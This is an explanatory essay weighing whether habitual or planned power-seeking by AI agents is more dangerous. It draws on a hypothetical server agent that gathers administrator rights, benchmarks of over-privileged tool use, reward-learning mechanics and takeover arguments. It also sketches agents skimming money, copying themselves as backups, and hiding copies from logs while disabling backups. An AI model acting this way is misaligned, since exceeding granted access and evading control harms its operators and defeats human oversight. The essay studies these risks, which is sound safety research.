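# Whether Reflexive or Deliberate Power-Seeking Is More Dangerous

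## What reflexive and deliberate power-seeking are, and what makes either dangerous

In AI safety research, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps power. In practice, this power is access to computers and data, money, computing capacity, influence over people, or freedom from shutdown and modification. Much of the early writing on the subject pictured deliberate power-seeking, in which a system has a use for power and plans how to get it. Power-seeking can also be reflexive, meaning that the system acquires power out of habit. Researchers disagree about which kind is more dangerous.

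Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that can issue commands and call software tools, to run its cloud servers. The agent clears full disks, restarts crashed services and adds machines when traffic rises. It starts each job with narrow permissions and can request wider ones, which it does on every job. The engineer on duty usually approves, nobody revokes the old permissions, and after some months the agent has administrator rights over most of the company's systems.

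Two very different agents could have filed those requests, possibly in identical words. The reflexive agent asks because wider permissions went with success in training, so starting a job now triggers the request. It has no planned use for the permissions. The deliberate agent asks because it has concluded that it will need them later, perhaps for a database migration next month, perhaps for something its owners would not like.

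Agents do behave roughly like this. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which could do the job. Six of the models chose a high-privilege tool while low-privilege ones were still untried in more than 30% of tasks. Infrastructure work, which is what the server agent does, was among the worst areas. DeepSeek-v3.2 overreached in 46.4% of those tasks, though Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so in only 7.1%. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, found overreach under ordinary working conditions, with nobody attacking or tricking the agent. Neither benchmark establishes whether the choice comes from habit or calculation, and Yang and colleagues leave the mechanism to later work.

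### Power, policies and habits

Power here means the ability to bring about many different outcomes. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines this old philosophical idea mathematically. Roughly, every possible outcome gets a random score between 0 and 1, to represent not knowing which goal an agent will have. An agent stuck with one outcome gets 1/2 on average, an agent that can choose the better of two gets 2/3, and more options raise the average further. The agent's power in a given situation is this average, excluding the score of the situation it starts in, which it cannot affect. One action seeks more power than another when it leads to situations where the average is higher.

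By this measure, administrator rights and staying switched on both count as power. The scores depend on which goals are averaged. For an agent whose only goal is to be off, the off state scores highest. The measure does not include motive, so both server agents count as seeking power.

A few more terms need fixing. A policy is the function, learned in training, that turns what a system observes into what it does. A habit is a learned link from a kind of situation to a kind of action, and it runs without a fresh calculation of consequences. Planning is comparing possible courses of action by their predicted results, then carrying out the one chosen. Reflexive power-seeking is acquiring or keeping power because a situation triggers a learned tendency to do so, without working out what the power is for. Deliberate power-seeking is acquiring or keeping power because the system predicted that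 doing so would serve an aim, and chose it for that reason. The aim need not be sinister. A server agent that gathers database rights for next month's migration is deliberate too. (Alexander Turner has also described a system that seeks power for its own sake, which complicates the division.)

The usual reason to expect power-seeking is instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for so many aims that systems with very different aims will tend to seek it. Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim for environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down. In these environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

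The instrumental convergence theorem applies whether or not a system plans, although the informal argument describes a clever system that reasons that money would help and so gets money. In the theorem, an optimal policy is a list of situations with the best action for each. A system could have computed the entries one by one, or training could have instilled them. If wider permissions help with many kinds of server job, then training on many kinds of server job will reward asking for them. Convergence therefore gives some reason to expect both server agents. How strong a reason is less clear, because the theorem covers optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left it to future work to extend the result to the policies that real training produces.

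### Working an answer out, or having it ready

The line between habit and planning has a more general form in machine learning, as the distinction between direct and amortized optimization.

Direct optimization computes a new answer for each situation. The standard example is tree search in chess. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the final positions, plays the move that leads to the best one, and discards the tree.

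Amortized optimization does the computing beforehand. Training fits a function to a great many situations and good answers, and the system then just runs the function. The term comes from statistics and borrows the accounting idea of spreading an expense over time. Training takes a lot of computation, but it serves every later use, and each use takes little. A chess program of this kind takes in a board position and produces a move at once. It needs to have learned from a huge number of games, whereas a tree-search program needs only the rules and enough computing time. Given more time, the tree-search program can search deeper and perhaps find a move that nobody has seen it play, while the learned function has nothing further to compute for the same board.

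In these terms, the reflexive server agent runs a learned function that outputs "file the request" at the start of a job. The deliberate agent does something like a search. It predicts how next month would go with and without the permissions, and picks the better option.

These are the two ends of a spectrum, and most capable systems sit somewhere between. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, used a learned network to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and a tree search to choose among the moves. People drive home without thinking about the route and then sit down to plan a house move. A language model produces each word with one pass through a learned function, which is a fairly pure form of amortized optimization. If the same model can write out a chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, it can set out options, predict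 how each would go and pick one. Networks trained without any planner may also do some planning internally. So a real server agent could well have the urge to ask by habit and then plan how to word the request. For now the two pure cases are more useful because they lead to different predictions.

### How reward leaves a habit behind

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. How does this produce an agent that asks for permissions it has no use for?

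The basic algorithm is the policy gradient. In the form known as REINFORCE, which Jamieson teaches in a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, the update after one attempt at a task is

Δθ = α · R(τ) · Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ is the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and Δθ is the change to them. τ is the whole attempt, and R(τ) is the reward it earned. At step t the agent was in situation sₜ and took action aₜ, and πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability its policy gave to that action. The expression after the sum sign is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely in that situation. The constant α scales the size of the change.

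R(τ) sits outside the sum, so the same number multiplies every step. For example, the server agent might clear a full disk in forty steps. At step 1 it asks for wider permissions, at step 23 it deletes the log files that were filling the disk, and at step 40 it reports success and receives a reward of 1. The update makes both the deletion and the permission request more likely next time, whether or not the request contributed to the result. Refined versions of the algorithm replace the raw reward with an advantage, a measure of how much better than expected the attempt went, so that a disappointing attempt makes its actions less likely. But Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on this problem, notes that REINFORCE and its popular successor GRPO still assign the same advantage to every token in an attempt, tokens being the small chunks of text that a language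 model produces one at a time.

Having only one verdict at the end hardly matters for a short answer to an arithmetic problem, but agents work for longer. Zhang puts their attempts at ten to more than a hundred turns, and cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns with a single verdict at the end.

On average, training should not make a useless request more common, because the agent also succeeds on jobs where it did not ask, and those successes make asking less likely. Suppose the agent asks on 20% of jobs, succeeds on 80% of them whether it asks or not, and has a single weight that sets the odds of asking. The formula then raises that weight by 0.8 after each success with a request and lowers it by 0.2 after each success without one (rarer actions get larger changes). Out of 100 jobs, 16 are successes with a request and 64 are successes without. The increases and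 decreases each total 12.8, so the weight does not change on average. Over a finite training run, chance can still move the odds of asking some way in either direction.

If one job in ten really needs the wider permissions, success without asking falls to 72%, the downward pushes fall to about 11.5, and the weight rises. Because asking carries no penalty and sometimes helps, the weight keeps rising until the agent asks on nearly every job, even though the request does no good on nine jobs in ten.

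This happened because the network treated all ten jobs as one kind of situation and the reward counted only finished jobs, with no penalty for permissions. Changing either condition weakens the habit. A network that could tell the tenth job from the rest would have reason to ask for permissions only on that job. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) adds a penalty for any authority an agent uses beyond what the task needs. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead changes how actions share the reward. After a success, its method estimates how necessary each action was and reduces the credit for steps that look irrelevant.

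It is hard to estimate what a step contributed. Zhang shows that a text log can leave open even whether the step helped or harmed. Suppose an agent asks for permissions exactly when the servers are busy, the log doesn't record how busy they were, and every job succeeds. The log would look the same whether the jobs run at busy times would have failed without the request or the jobs run at quiet times would have failed with it.

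Psychologists have known the general mechanism for a century as the law of effect, under which a reward strengthens the link between a situation and whatever the animal did there. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that pressed a lever for food while a tone sounded. After 66 sessions and more than a thousand rewarded presses, they were still pressing for the sake of the food rather than out of habit. In a later experiment, rats that could earn food in every tone formed a habit, while rats that could earn it in only half the tones did not. Bouton suggests that an animal stops attending to what it does once the reward is certain. Nothing in the formula above corresponds to that, so it would be rash to assume the finding carries over to networks, but it does show that counting repetitions is not enough to diagnose a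 habit.

### Three tests

To make the food worthless, the experimenter gives the rat the pellets it used to earn by pressing a lever, but in a separate session, and then injects it with something that makes it sick. The rat is later returned to the lever with no food on offer. If it was pressing for the pellets, it now presses less, but if it was pressing out of habit, it keeps going even though it would refuse a pellet. Theorists have long linked this contrast to the one between planning and learned response. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes how they came to model the first rat as using a model of the world and the second as acting without one.

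The equivalent test for AI is to make the power useless and see whether the agent still seeks it. For example, an experimenter could tell the server agent that its account will close when this job ends, and that any new permissions will lapse with it. A reflexive agent would still ask for permissions, even though a deliberate agent would no longer have a reason to. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how to run such an experiment on a machine. The experimenter trains one copy of the agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then devalues the outcome, either by telling the agent or by silently setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase. The agent gets no feedback during the test, so it can't learn from the test itself.

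A devaluation test can mistake deliberate behavior for habit if the outcome still has value to the subject. In earlier experiments, people who had eaten their fill of a snack often kept working to earn more of it, and some researchers concluded that they had formed a habit within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of them wanted the food for later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students and money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss, and most of the apparent habits disappeared. This is a serious worry for tests of power-seeking because power, unlike a food pellet, is by definition useful for many things. A deliberate agent that keeps asking for power after the tester has ruled out next month's migration may have another use in mind, or may not believe the tester.

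A test could break the link between asking for permissions and getting them, while leaving the permissions as valuable as before. The company would grant them automatically on every job and watch whether the requests continue. In a similar test, animals press less once food comes whether or not they press, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes. The method has worked poorly in people, as Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

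A different test is to block the usual route and see whether the agent finds another. Suppose the company removes the request form. The reflexive agent gets on with the job without the permissions, or keeps trying to use the form. The deliberate agent still has its reason for wanting the permissions, so it may write to an engineer or use a password that someone left in a configuration file.

A change of route is the relevant evidence here, because persistence alone proves little. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) had models build a tower of blocks that collapsed partway, and treated a fresh attempt as a natural sign of pursuing a goal. By the paper's own account, however, another of its measures, which counts repeated measurements, cannot separate habitual from deliberate behaviour, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. Even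 a change of route may not be deliberate. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in 5 cases, did so after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The model may have reasoned that stronger tools were more likely to work, or it may have had a habit of reaching for a stronger tool after an error message. The test is therefore most informative when training is unlikely to have included the route left open.

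It can also miss an incompetent planner. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that consistently fails may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it. The study used ordinary capability tests first, then examined the network's internal activity for information about the goal.

The remaining test varies what the system can foresee. An agent is asked to clear the same disk twice, once with a migration in next month's calendar and once with an empty calendar. A deliberate agent asks for database rights when it can foresee needing them, while a reflexive agent asks at the same rate both times. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) comes close to this design. Labels showing how much privilege each tool carried reduced premature use of powerful tools in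 every model where such use was common enough to measure, and irrelevant labels in the same format did not. The behaviour therefore responds to information, but the labels described the tools rather than the future, and a habit can respond to a label as it would to any other cue. A stricter version of the calendar test would make the agent infer the need, with the calendar naming the team that is moving and a separate file naming the database that team uses.

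All of these tests measure behaviour, and Schulz and Scheuber caution that behaviour alone does little to narrow down the explanation, because simple tasks have many solutions. They would give most weight to silencing the network's pathway from cue to response and checking whether sensitivity to outcomes returns. This works only if an experimenter can tell the network's habit and planning components apart.

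### Five questions about danger

Knowing which of the two server agents one has is not enough to tell how much to worry. People who disagree about them often mean different things by "dangerous", and five questions distinguish those meanings.

- How often does it happen? The share of tasks on which Yang and colleagues' models overreached is an answer of this kind. An agent can ask for more on every job, or once a year.
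- How much power can it gain? A thousand small requests and a single stolen administrator password can lead to the same place, so a count of requests does not answer this. It matters whether the gains add up, and whether they stop at what a form has to offer.
- How visible is it? A check on finished work will miss an agent that does the job correctly with ten times the access it needed. Nor will extra permissions stand out in most companies. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which the accounts on cloud systems used only 1% of the permissions they held.
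- How easily can people correct it? Correction means retraining the system, restricting it, or taking back what it has acquired. Each can fail in its own way: retraining may leave the tendency in place, and an agent with enough access may be able to undo a restriction.
- Does it respond to incentives? If the company announces that it will audit every request and retire any agent that asks without cause, one agent may stop asking and another may carry on as before. The one that stops is easier to deter. It may also start again when the audits end.

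## The case that reflexive power-seeking is less dangerous

People who consider the reflexive server agent less dangerous are mostly thinking about how much power it could gain. It may overreach on every job and still never get beyond the permissions that its request form has to offer. Their argument is about takeover, in which an AI system or group of systems seizes control from people by a course of action that it chose for that end. It can be put in four lines:

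1. A takeover requires many coordinated steps that training never rewarded.
2. Only planning finds such steps.
3. A habit does not plan.
4. So a habit cannot carry out a takeover.

To seize the company's systems so thoroughly that the engineers could no longer remove it, the server agent would probably have to copy itself to machines elsewhere, keep the copying out of the logs, and disable the backups, all in an order that raised no alarm until it was too late. None of these steps helps to clear a disk, so training has never rewarded the sequence. A planner doesn't need that training if it can predict where the steps lead.

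The premise that agents can find the steps to a takeover only by planning is much more likely to hold if one step does not lead naturally to the next. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps, and each has a one in a hundred chance of occurring by habit at the right moment. If the steps are independent, the chance of all ten is 1 in 10²⁰, which is negligible even with a billion agents. But if each step, once taken, leads to the next half the time, the chance is about 1 in 50,000, and the full sequence would occur about 20,000 times among a billion agents.

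The premise that a habit does not plan is true by definition. So is part of the conclusion, because a takeover involves choosing a course of action for its result. But to conclude that reflexive power-seeking is less dangerous, one also has to believe that takeover is the main thing to fear. Someone who thinks people could lose control through many small gains, without anyone aiming at that result, can accept all four lines and still worry about the reflexive agent.

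### What a takeover asks of a system

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated a roughly 5% chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He later raised the estimate to more than 10%. His argument covers only systems that outperform the best people at some kind of work that brings power, such as science or persuasion. The systems must also use a model of the world to make plans, which they carry out, and that model must be accurate enough to represent what they could do with power over people. A system that runs purely on habit doesn't plan this way, however skilled it is, so the estimate doesn't cover it.

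The restriction follows from his worry about instrumental convergence in capable agents that plan. He contrasts such agents with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up, whereas a planner would look for ways around them. The reflexive server agent is more like the contamination, since it does not look for a way around an obstacle.

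Carlsmith leaves habits out of his argument, but he does not claim to have shown that they are safe. He describes his subject as one of many versions of the worry about AI. His report gives a reason to fear planners, but it gives no estimate of the risk from habits to compare with the risk from planners.

In a later essay, Carlsmith took the planning condition apart. He wanted to know what has to be true of an AI system before it goes rogue, by which he means seeking power in problematic ways that people did not intend. In the central cases, he requires all of the following:

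- The system can search over plans, choose between them by some criterion, and execute its choice.
- Planning drives the behaviour in question. A language model may be able to plan and still produce an output that no plan lies behind.
- The system's later behaviour is coherent enough to finish the plan, so that it does not drop the plan halfway for some other priority.
- Its search includes plans for gaining power, which means that it understands its situation well enough to recognise them.
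- It cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world.
- It cares far enough ahead. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers, but it may not have time.
- Its incentives, taken together, favour the attempt.

The reflexive server agent may well be able to plan, but its permission requests are not part of a plan, so they cannot be the start of a takeover in Carlsmith's sense. The same is true of power-seeking by many deliberate agents. An agent that gathers database rights for next month's migration has an aim that ends next month, and it may never consider a plan that its owners would object to. The case for treating habits as less dangerous is therefore a comparison with a fairly select group of planners.

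Carlsmith spends most of his effort on the incentives, which he thinks people have analysed too little. A system compares its best way of going rogue with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it and a life on the run if she does. Carlsmith draws the comparison as a diagram. As a rough inequality, the theft is worth attempting when

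p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Here p is the chance of success, A is how much she values the money in those circumstances, I is how much she minds the lying and stealing, F is how bad failure would be, and S is how satisfied she is with keeping her job. Suppose A is 10, I is 3, F is 8 and S is 2. At even odds the left side is −0.5, so she stays in her job. Her chance of success would have to be better than two in three before stealing made sense.

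This explains why so much of the older writing on AI risk could go quickly from "power would be useful" to "the system will take over". It described a system that could take over easily and in many ways. With p close to 1, how bad failure would be hardly matters, and with so many routes, the system can find one it has little objection to. It then only needs to value the result more than the alternative. For a weaker system, all the terms matter, and Carlsmith finds the argument that its incentives will favour an attempt much less clear. A planner that meets every other condition may therefore not attempt a takeover. The reflexive agent makes no such comparison, so it never concludes that an attempt is worthwhile or that it is too risky.

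Carlsmith writes that systems which lack the prerequisites "aren't dangerous in this way", and he expects that they could still do a great deal of useful intellectual work. But he thinks AI agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and aims. Companies want assistants that can finish a week-long coding project or run a business, and an assistant that can do that has to plan, stick to its plan and aim for a particular result. So even if the argument is sound, it could apply to fewer and fewer of the systems that people build.

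### Whether training produces long-range aims

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thinks the general usefulness of power leads to dangerous behaviour only in agents whose final goals, the things they want for their own sake, are large enough to benefit from it. He gives the example of ordering a coffee. Ordering ten would slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives, but people don't do this, and saving money is only part of the reason. They see the task as getting a coffee, not as maximising the probability that one arrives. An AI system might think of "run this factory" in the same limited way.

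Ngo thinks an AI system's aims could outgrow its training, just as some people try to shape the world over centuries although evolution never selected for that. He also allows that a system could have power as its final goal and seek it while lacking planning and many of the other abilities he associates with agency. This leaves a gap in the argument that reflexive power-seeking is less dangerous, because training that rewards acquiring power might directly instil a desire for it.

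*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical online essay, considers the prior question of whether training would give a system lasting aims at all. It examines two well-known stories. In the first, deceptive alignment, a system acquires a long-term goal of its own and behaves well during training because doing so serves that goal. In the second, reward maximization, a system comes to value reward for its own sake and, once people no longer control it, seizes whatever issues the reward.

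Both stories depend on an assumption the author calls Consequentialist Planning. The assumption is that training, by default, gives a system preferences about the state of the world that stay the same across tasks and extend past the end of the current training episode, and that the system chooses its actions because it judges that they will best satisfy those preferences.

Without long-term preferences, a system has no lasting goal to protect by behaving well. If it values reward only within the current episode, it has no obvious reason to take over after deployment. If a system had long-term preferences but did not plan, those preferences would not govern its actions.

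The author grants that AI systems will have goals in an ordinary sense. A rat that has learned to walk three steps and press a lever will walk six if it starts farther away, so it makes sense to describe it as trying to reach the lever. A useful AI system will show the same flexibility, whether it is making sure that a user gets to a meeting next Thursday or working on a scientific question. Each job may involve planning, even beyond the current episode, but the two jobs need not serve the same outcome. As the author reads it, much of the case for Consequentialist Planning shows only that the system pursues some outcome in each episode, whereas the takeover stories require it to pursue the same outcome in every episode.

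There is also reason to expect training to work against such an outcome. A deceptively aligned system must be able to do whatever a straightforwardly helpful one does, while also storing a lasting goal and working out from it that helping is the best policy for now. The extra goal earns no reward, and any effect it has during training competes with the behaviour that does, so the updates should tend to gradually remove it.

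Defenders of the deceptive story reply that vastly more goals would lead a system to fake good behaviour than would match what people want. The author answers with a parody by Quintin Pope, in which an image generator could draw a llama in its early layers and erase it before producing the picture the user requested. Because there are a great many possible llamas, the same reasoning implies that nearly all image generators should be secretly drawing them. Counting possible goals is informative only if there is already some reason to think the system has a goal of that kind.

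The usefulness of power doesn't guarantee that a system will seek it. Almost anyone who likes money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people don't because they care about other things too. A system that pursues its task because it is trying to be helpful might leave power alone for a similar reason.

In the comments on *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, one reader objected that a goal limited to a single episode might be enough to lead to takeover. A system that can hack could make its episode as long as it liked, or spend the first half of it building a successor that takes over. This is a good objection to any argument that relies on short horizons alone. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* does not claim to make a watertight case, and it accepts that other AI risks do not involve Consequentialist Planning.

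The essay supports the view that habits are less dangerous by adding to the list of things that a reflexive system lacks, since a habit supplies neither the lasting preferences nor the planning. It is not a defence of habits as such, because its helpful assistant plans for each task it receives. It also gives a reason to doubt that view. If training seldom produces planners with lasting aims, then the most dangerous kind of deliberate power-seeking is rare. Showing that habits cannot carry out a takeover does not settle whether a rare and severe danger is worse than a common and milder one.

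### Rote behaviour and imitation

*Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a more direct comparison. During training, an action earns reward, the reward strengthens the behaviour behind the action, that behaviour gains influence over what the deployed system does, and that influence has further consequences. A system's motivation could be aimed at any point along this chain. Redwood concludes, from argument rather than experiment, that motivations aimed further along it tend to be more dangerous and harder to notice.

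If developers honestly offered a system that wants reward on its current task control of its own reward inside a sealed-off environment, it would probably accept, if it believed them, and so reveal what it wants. A system that wants influence after deployment would decline, because accepting would lead the developers to remove it. Redwood considers this second system a fairly high risk once it is capable enough to be confident of disempowering people. Redwood also ranks schemers, which want influence for the sake of some further goal, among the most dangerous systems and the least noticeable. A system that cares only about the payoff from its present action is less dangerous because it could do very little to take over the world with a single action, although Redwood warns that the actions might in effect collude.

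Rote behaviour comes earlier on the chain than any of these. Redwood's example is a system that hard-codes the expected answers to faulty test cases. Redwood suspects that such behaviour is less dangerous because it is less ambitious and is likely to be coherent only in the circumstances where people usually deploy the system.

This is a suspicion raised in a post about other things, and its example is cheating on tests, not acquiring power. The lack of ambition seems to carry over to the reflexive server agent, which has no use in mind for its permissions. But administrator rights that the agent gained in March still work in September, while a faked test result is of little use once the test is over. The claim about familiar circumstances is empirical and depends on what happens to habits in unfamiliar settings.

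Redwood Research's ranking also does not exactly match the distinction between habit and planning, because it sorts motivations by their aims. Redwood notes that a system can behave as though it wanted the payoff from each action without reasoning about it every time, since training can store most of the reasoning in advance. A broad enough habit could therefore produce much the same behavior as one of the more worrying motivations.

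Another way to build a system out of learned responses is to train it to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* argues that even a very advanced system of this kind would probably not cause human extinction. No one has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had that control. An advanced imitator should therefore be unlikely to do both, because that would be a terrible imitation of a person.

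Cohen and Hutter address the worry that a good imitator of people must contain a planner, because people plan, and that this planner might discover that controlling humanity would serve its ends. They reply that it would be modelling human planning, which is decent and a bit lazy, and does not involve seizing every available resource. They add that computing a plan does not carry it out. An imitator that works out how a person would order computer parts by email has stored values in memory but has not sent an email.

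They argue separately against the possibility that a planner bides its time during training. Such a planner would have to let the imitation of human behaviour through unchanged every time, or training would alter the planner. If a component does nothing else, training can replace it with something simpler.

The argument's main weakness here is that it covers only systems trained to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter explicitly exempt reinforcement learners such as the server agent, so their argument gives no reason to think that agent's habit of asking for permissions is safe. The safety they describe also comes from imitating people, not from a lack of planning. Since many people gather money and influence, a faithful copy of an ambitious person would presumably do so too, short of total control.

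Perhaps the most useful support comes from two philosophers who mostly argue the other side. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the view that an AI system far more capable than people, with goals its designers did not intend, could well try to take over. They consider the objection that such a system might have no overall goal to maximise, and might instead act on many competing heuristics, or rules of thumb, each operating only in certain contexts. They are not persuaded that this removes the danger, because they expect very advanced systems to plan, and they argue that heuristics may be enough for dangerous power-seeking even in systems that do not.

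Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung nonetheless concede that AI systems that follow heuristics and don't plan may be less inclined towards extreme power-seeking, and so may pose a lower takeover risk. This matters to them because the usual remedy for takeover risk, making AI systems pursue their operators' goals more faithfully, also makes the systems more useful to operators who want to dominate everyone else. They list research on building systems that don't plan among the directions that could reduce takeover risk without increasing the risk of misuse. They also warn that the hypothesis of a lower takeover risk still needs empirical support from complex environments.

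## The case that reflexive power-seeking is at least as dangerous

The reflexive server agent could be at least as dangerous as the deliberate one, even if a habit cannot carry out a takeover, because a habit of acquiring power might appear in far more systems and last longer. The AI researcher Alexander Turner, lead author of the theorem on optimal policies, has argued for worrying about such a tendency. He calls it intrinsic power-seeking, meaning that a system seeks power for its own sake, in addition to any power it seeks as a means to something else.

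### From "power for this task" to "power"

Turner's argument has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. Doing so will reinforce behaviour that completes tasks reliably, and will generalise it.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The systems will complete those tasks by seeking it.
5. Training will therefore keep reinforcing actions that gained power.
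6. The parts of the network that training reinforces will give priority to gaining power for the system's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

Turner concludes that the system will seek power for itself when it can. He has published two versions of the argument. In the version on his own site, the sixth premise is "likely" to hold. In the forum version, it has only a "decent chance" of holding, and the conclusion is correspondingly weaker.

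The first five premises are hard to dispute. An agent that manages servers needs permissions for some jobs, a purchasing agent needs a budget, and a research agent needs computing time. A company that wants its database moved will want an agent that gets the permissions to move it.

The argument depends most on the sixth premise. Suppose the server agent requests wider permissions, gets them, clears the disk and earns its reward. The request could have come from a tendency to get the permissions a job needs, or from a tendency to get permissions whether or not the job needs them. Both lead to the same request and the same reward, so training might strengthen either. Turner concludes that judging the result, or even the visible steps, will not reliably distinguish the two tendencies. He would like to base the reward on the network's internal activity instead.

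But if the reward cannot distinguish the two tendencies, it gives no reason to expect the broader one over the narrower one. Some other factor would have to favour the broader tendency. It might be easier to learn, since the agent need not work out what each job requires, but a penalty for needless permissions would discourage it. "Decent chance" therefore seems the better-supported wording.

In at least one experiment, a means became an end. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys. The agent learned to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys are a simple form of access, so this is fairly close to what Turner has in mind. Thorstad, who is sceptical of arguments about power-seeking, doubts that a model trained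 on vast amounts of text would make the same mistake. When he suggested the strategy to GPT-4o, it explained that hoarding keys would be counterproductive. This is some evidence that such a model would not confuse means and ends so crudely, but a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. The models that overreached in Yang and colleagues' tasks could very likely have explained the case for minimal permissions.

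People can also put the confusion of means with ends into the reward themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) points out that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, an engineer who thinks that well-prepared agents have wide access might give a server agent a few extra points for having it. In a simple example constructed in the paper, even a slight mixture led an agent that maximised the reward to do badly by the true goal. A small error in the reward can therefore do disproportionate damage, though the example doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

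### A little extra, just in case

Turner illustrates intrinsic power-seeking with a made-up story. When the tendency is weak, an AI system reserves a bit more computing power than its experiments need, bargains too aggressively, and skims some of the money it earns for its user into its own Bitcoin wallet. He considers this annoying and wasteful but not dangerous, and compares it to a statistical bias.

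Turner does call the strong form of reflexive power-seeking dangerous. In this form, the system copies itself to other machines in case something happens to the original. It might explain in its chain of thought that its current setup could be interrupted, and that spending a small sum on a backup would help it serve the user. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning. The system may have no long-term goal and may even care about people. It might also believe its own explanation, in which case asking it to look for the problem would not help much.

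Turner doesn't show that the weak form turns into the strong one, and more training of the same kind would not obviously make that happen. A stronger habit of filing requests would lead the system to file more requests, but copying a network to a rented cluster is a different action, which the company presumably never rewarded. A habit would lead to copying only if its trigger were quite abstract, something like any opportunity to gain security or resources, and the system recognised copying as such an opportunity.

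A capable system might well reason about how to gain power, with the habit supplying only the inclination. That is no longer purely reflexive, because a system that compares several ways of gaining power and picks the best is seeking power deliberately, even if power is its only goal. So on Turner's own assessment, the form that looks most like a pure habit is the harmless one, at least when each act is considered separately.

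In the introduction to his earlier doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) also imagined agents that plan. These agents came to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions with other AI systems, because these had improved their performance in training. They then used learned planning to take power from people. In his later argument, the tendency to seek power arises in the same way, but the agents need not plan a takeover.

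Turner supports the later argument by drawing a parallel with sycophancy, chatbots' frequent habit of flattering users or echoing their opinions. He hypothesises that chatbots trained to give answers raters approve of happen to produce flattery, that raters reward it, and that training then strengthens circuits that favour agreeing with the user as well as answering the question. A chatbot that praises a bad poem probably isn't following a plan, so sycophancy is a plausible example of a broad tendency that doesn't require one.

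Flattery is an imperfect parallel for reflexive power-seeking. Raters reward flattery directly because their job is to give approval, whereas power earns a reward only when it helps with a task. We can also learn little from flattery about how power accumulates, because a chatbot that obtains administrator rights can use them the next day, while one that praises a poem gains nothing it can use later.

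### Why a habit might be worse

The case for fearing the habit comes down to four claims.

An agent that seeks power by reflex does so in every task. Suppose a company has 200 such agents managing its servers, each doing 50 jobs a day and requesting one permission it doesn't need on each job. If the approval process grants one in a hundred of these 10,000 daily requests, the agents gain 100 needless permissions a day, or 36,500 a year. An agent that seeks power deliberately might make only one attempt in that year, although one well-chosen attempt could matter more than all of those permissions.

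Reflexive power-seeking follows no single plan, so an investigator who reads the agent's chain of thought for signs of a plot will not find one. Turner notes that in the weak form he describes, every decision except skimming the money could pass for an innocent mistake. He also says the grader may have the same tendency as the system it grades, which would make it a poor judge. However, a bias that appears on every job leaves a pattern across thousands of jobs, which an investigator may spot by counting requests.

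Reflexive power-seeking also continues after it has served its purpose. A planner preparing for next month's migration can stop once the migration is over, but a reflexive agent has no such stopping point. This is a good reason to prefer a planner with a modest aim, but a planner with an open-ended aim may not stop either.

Finally, small gains add up. In a second scenario in Turner's thesis, thousands of narrow machine-learning systems compete for people's attention and money, as Facebook's already does. The systems eventually become difficult or impossible to uproot, and humanity has in effect lost control of the future without any system having planned it. Turner calls his scenarios implausibly specific and doesn't expect them to happen exactly as described. How fast gains accumulate depends on how long they last and how often people take them back. Of the effects described in the four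 claims, only accumulation could turn a nuisance into a disaster.

### Whether the habit is anything new

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that he could see no difference between an intrinsic drive for power and the familiar instrumental one. An agent that does many kinds of tasks for many people will sometimes face unreliable hardware or an unexpected bill, so it makes sense for it to keep some savings and a little spare computing power, even if it can't say what they are for. An agent that never kept such reserves would be a bad agent. Gwern compared keeping them to buying insurance or adding checks to new code, which usually achieve nothing but sometimes help.

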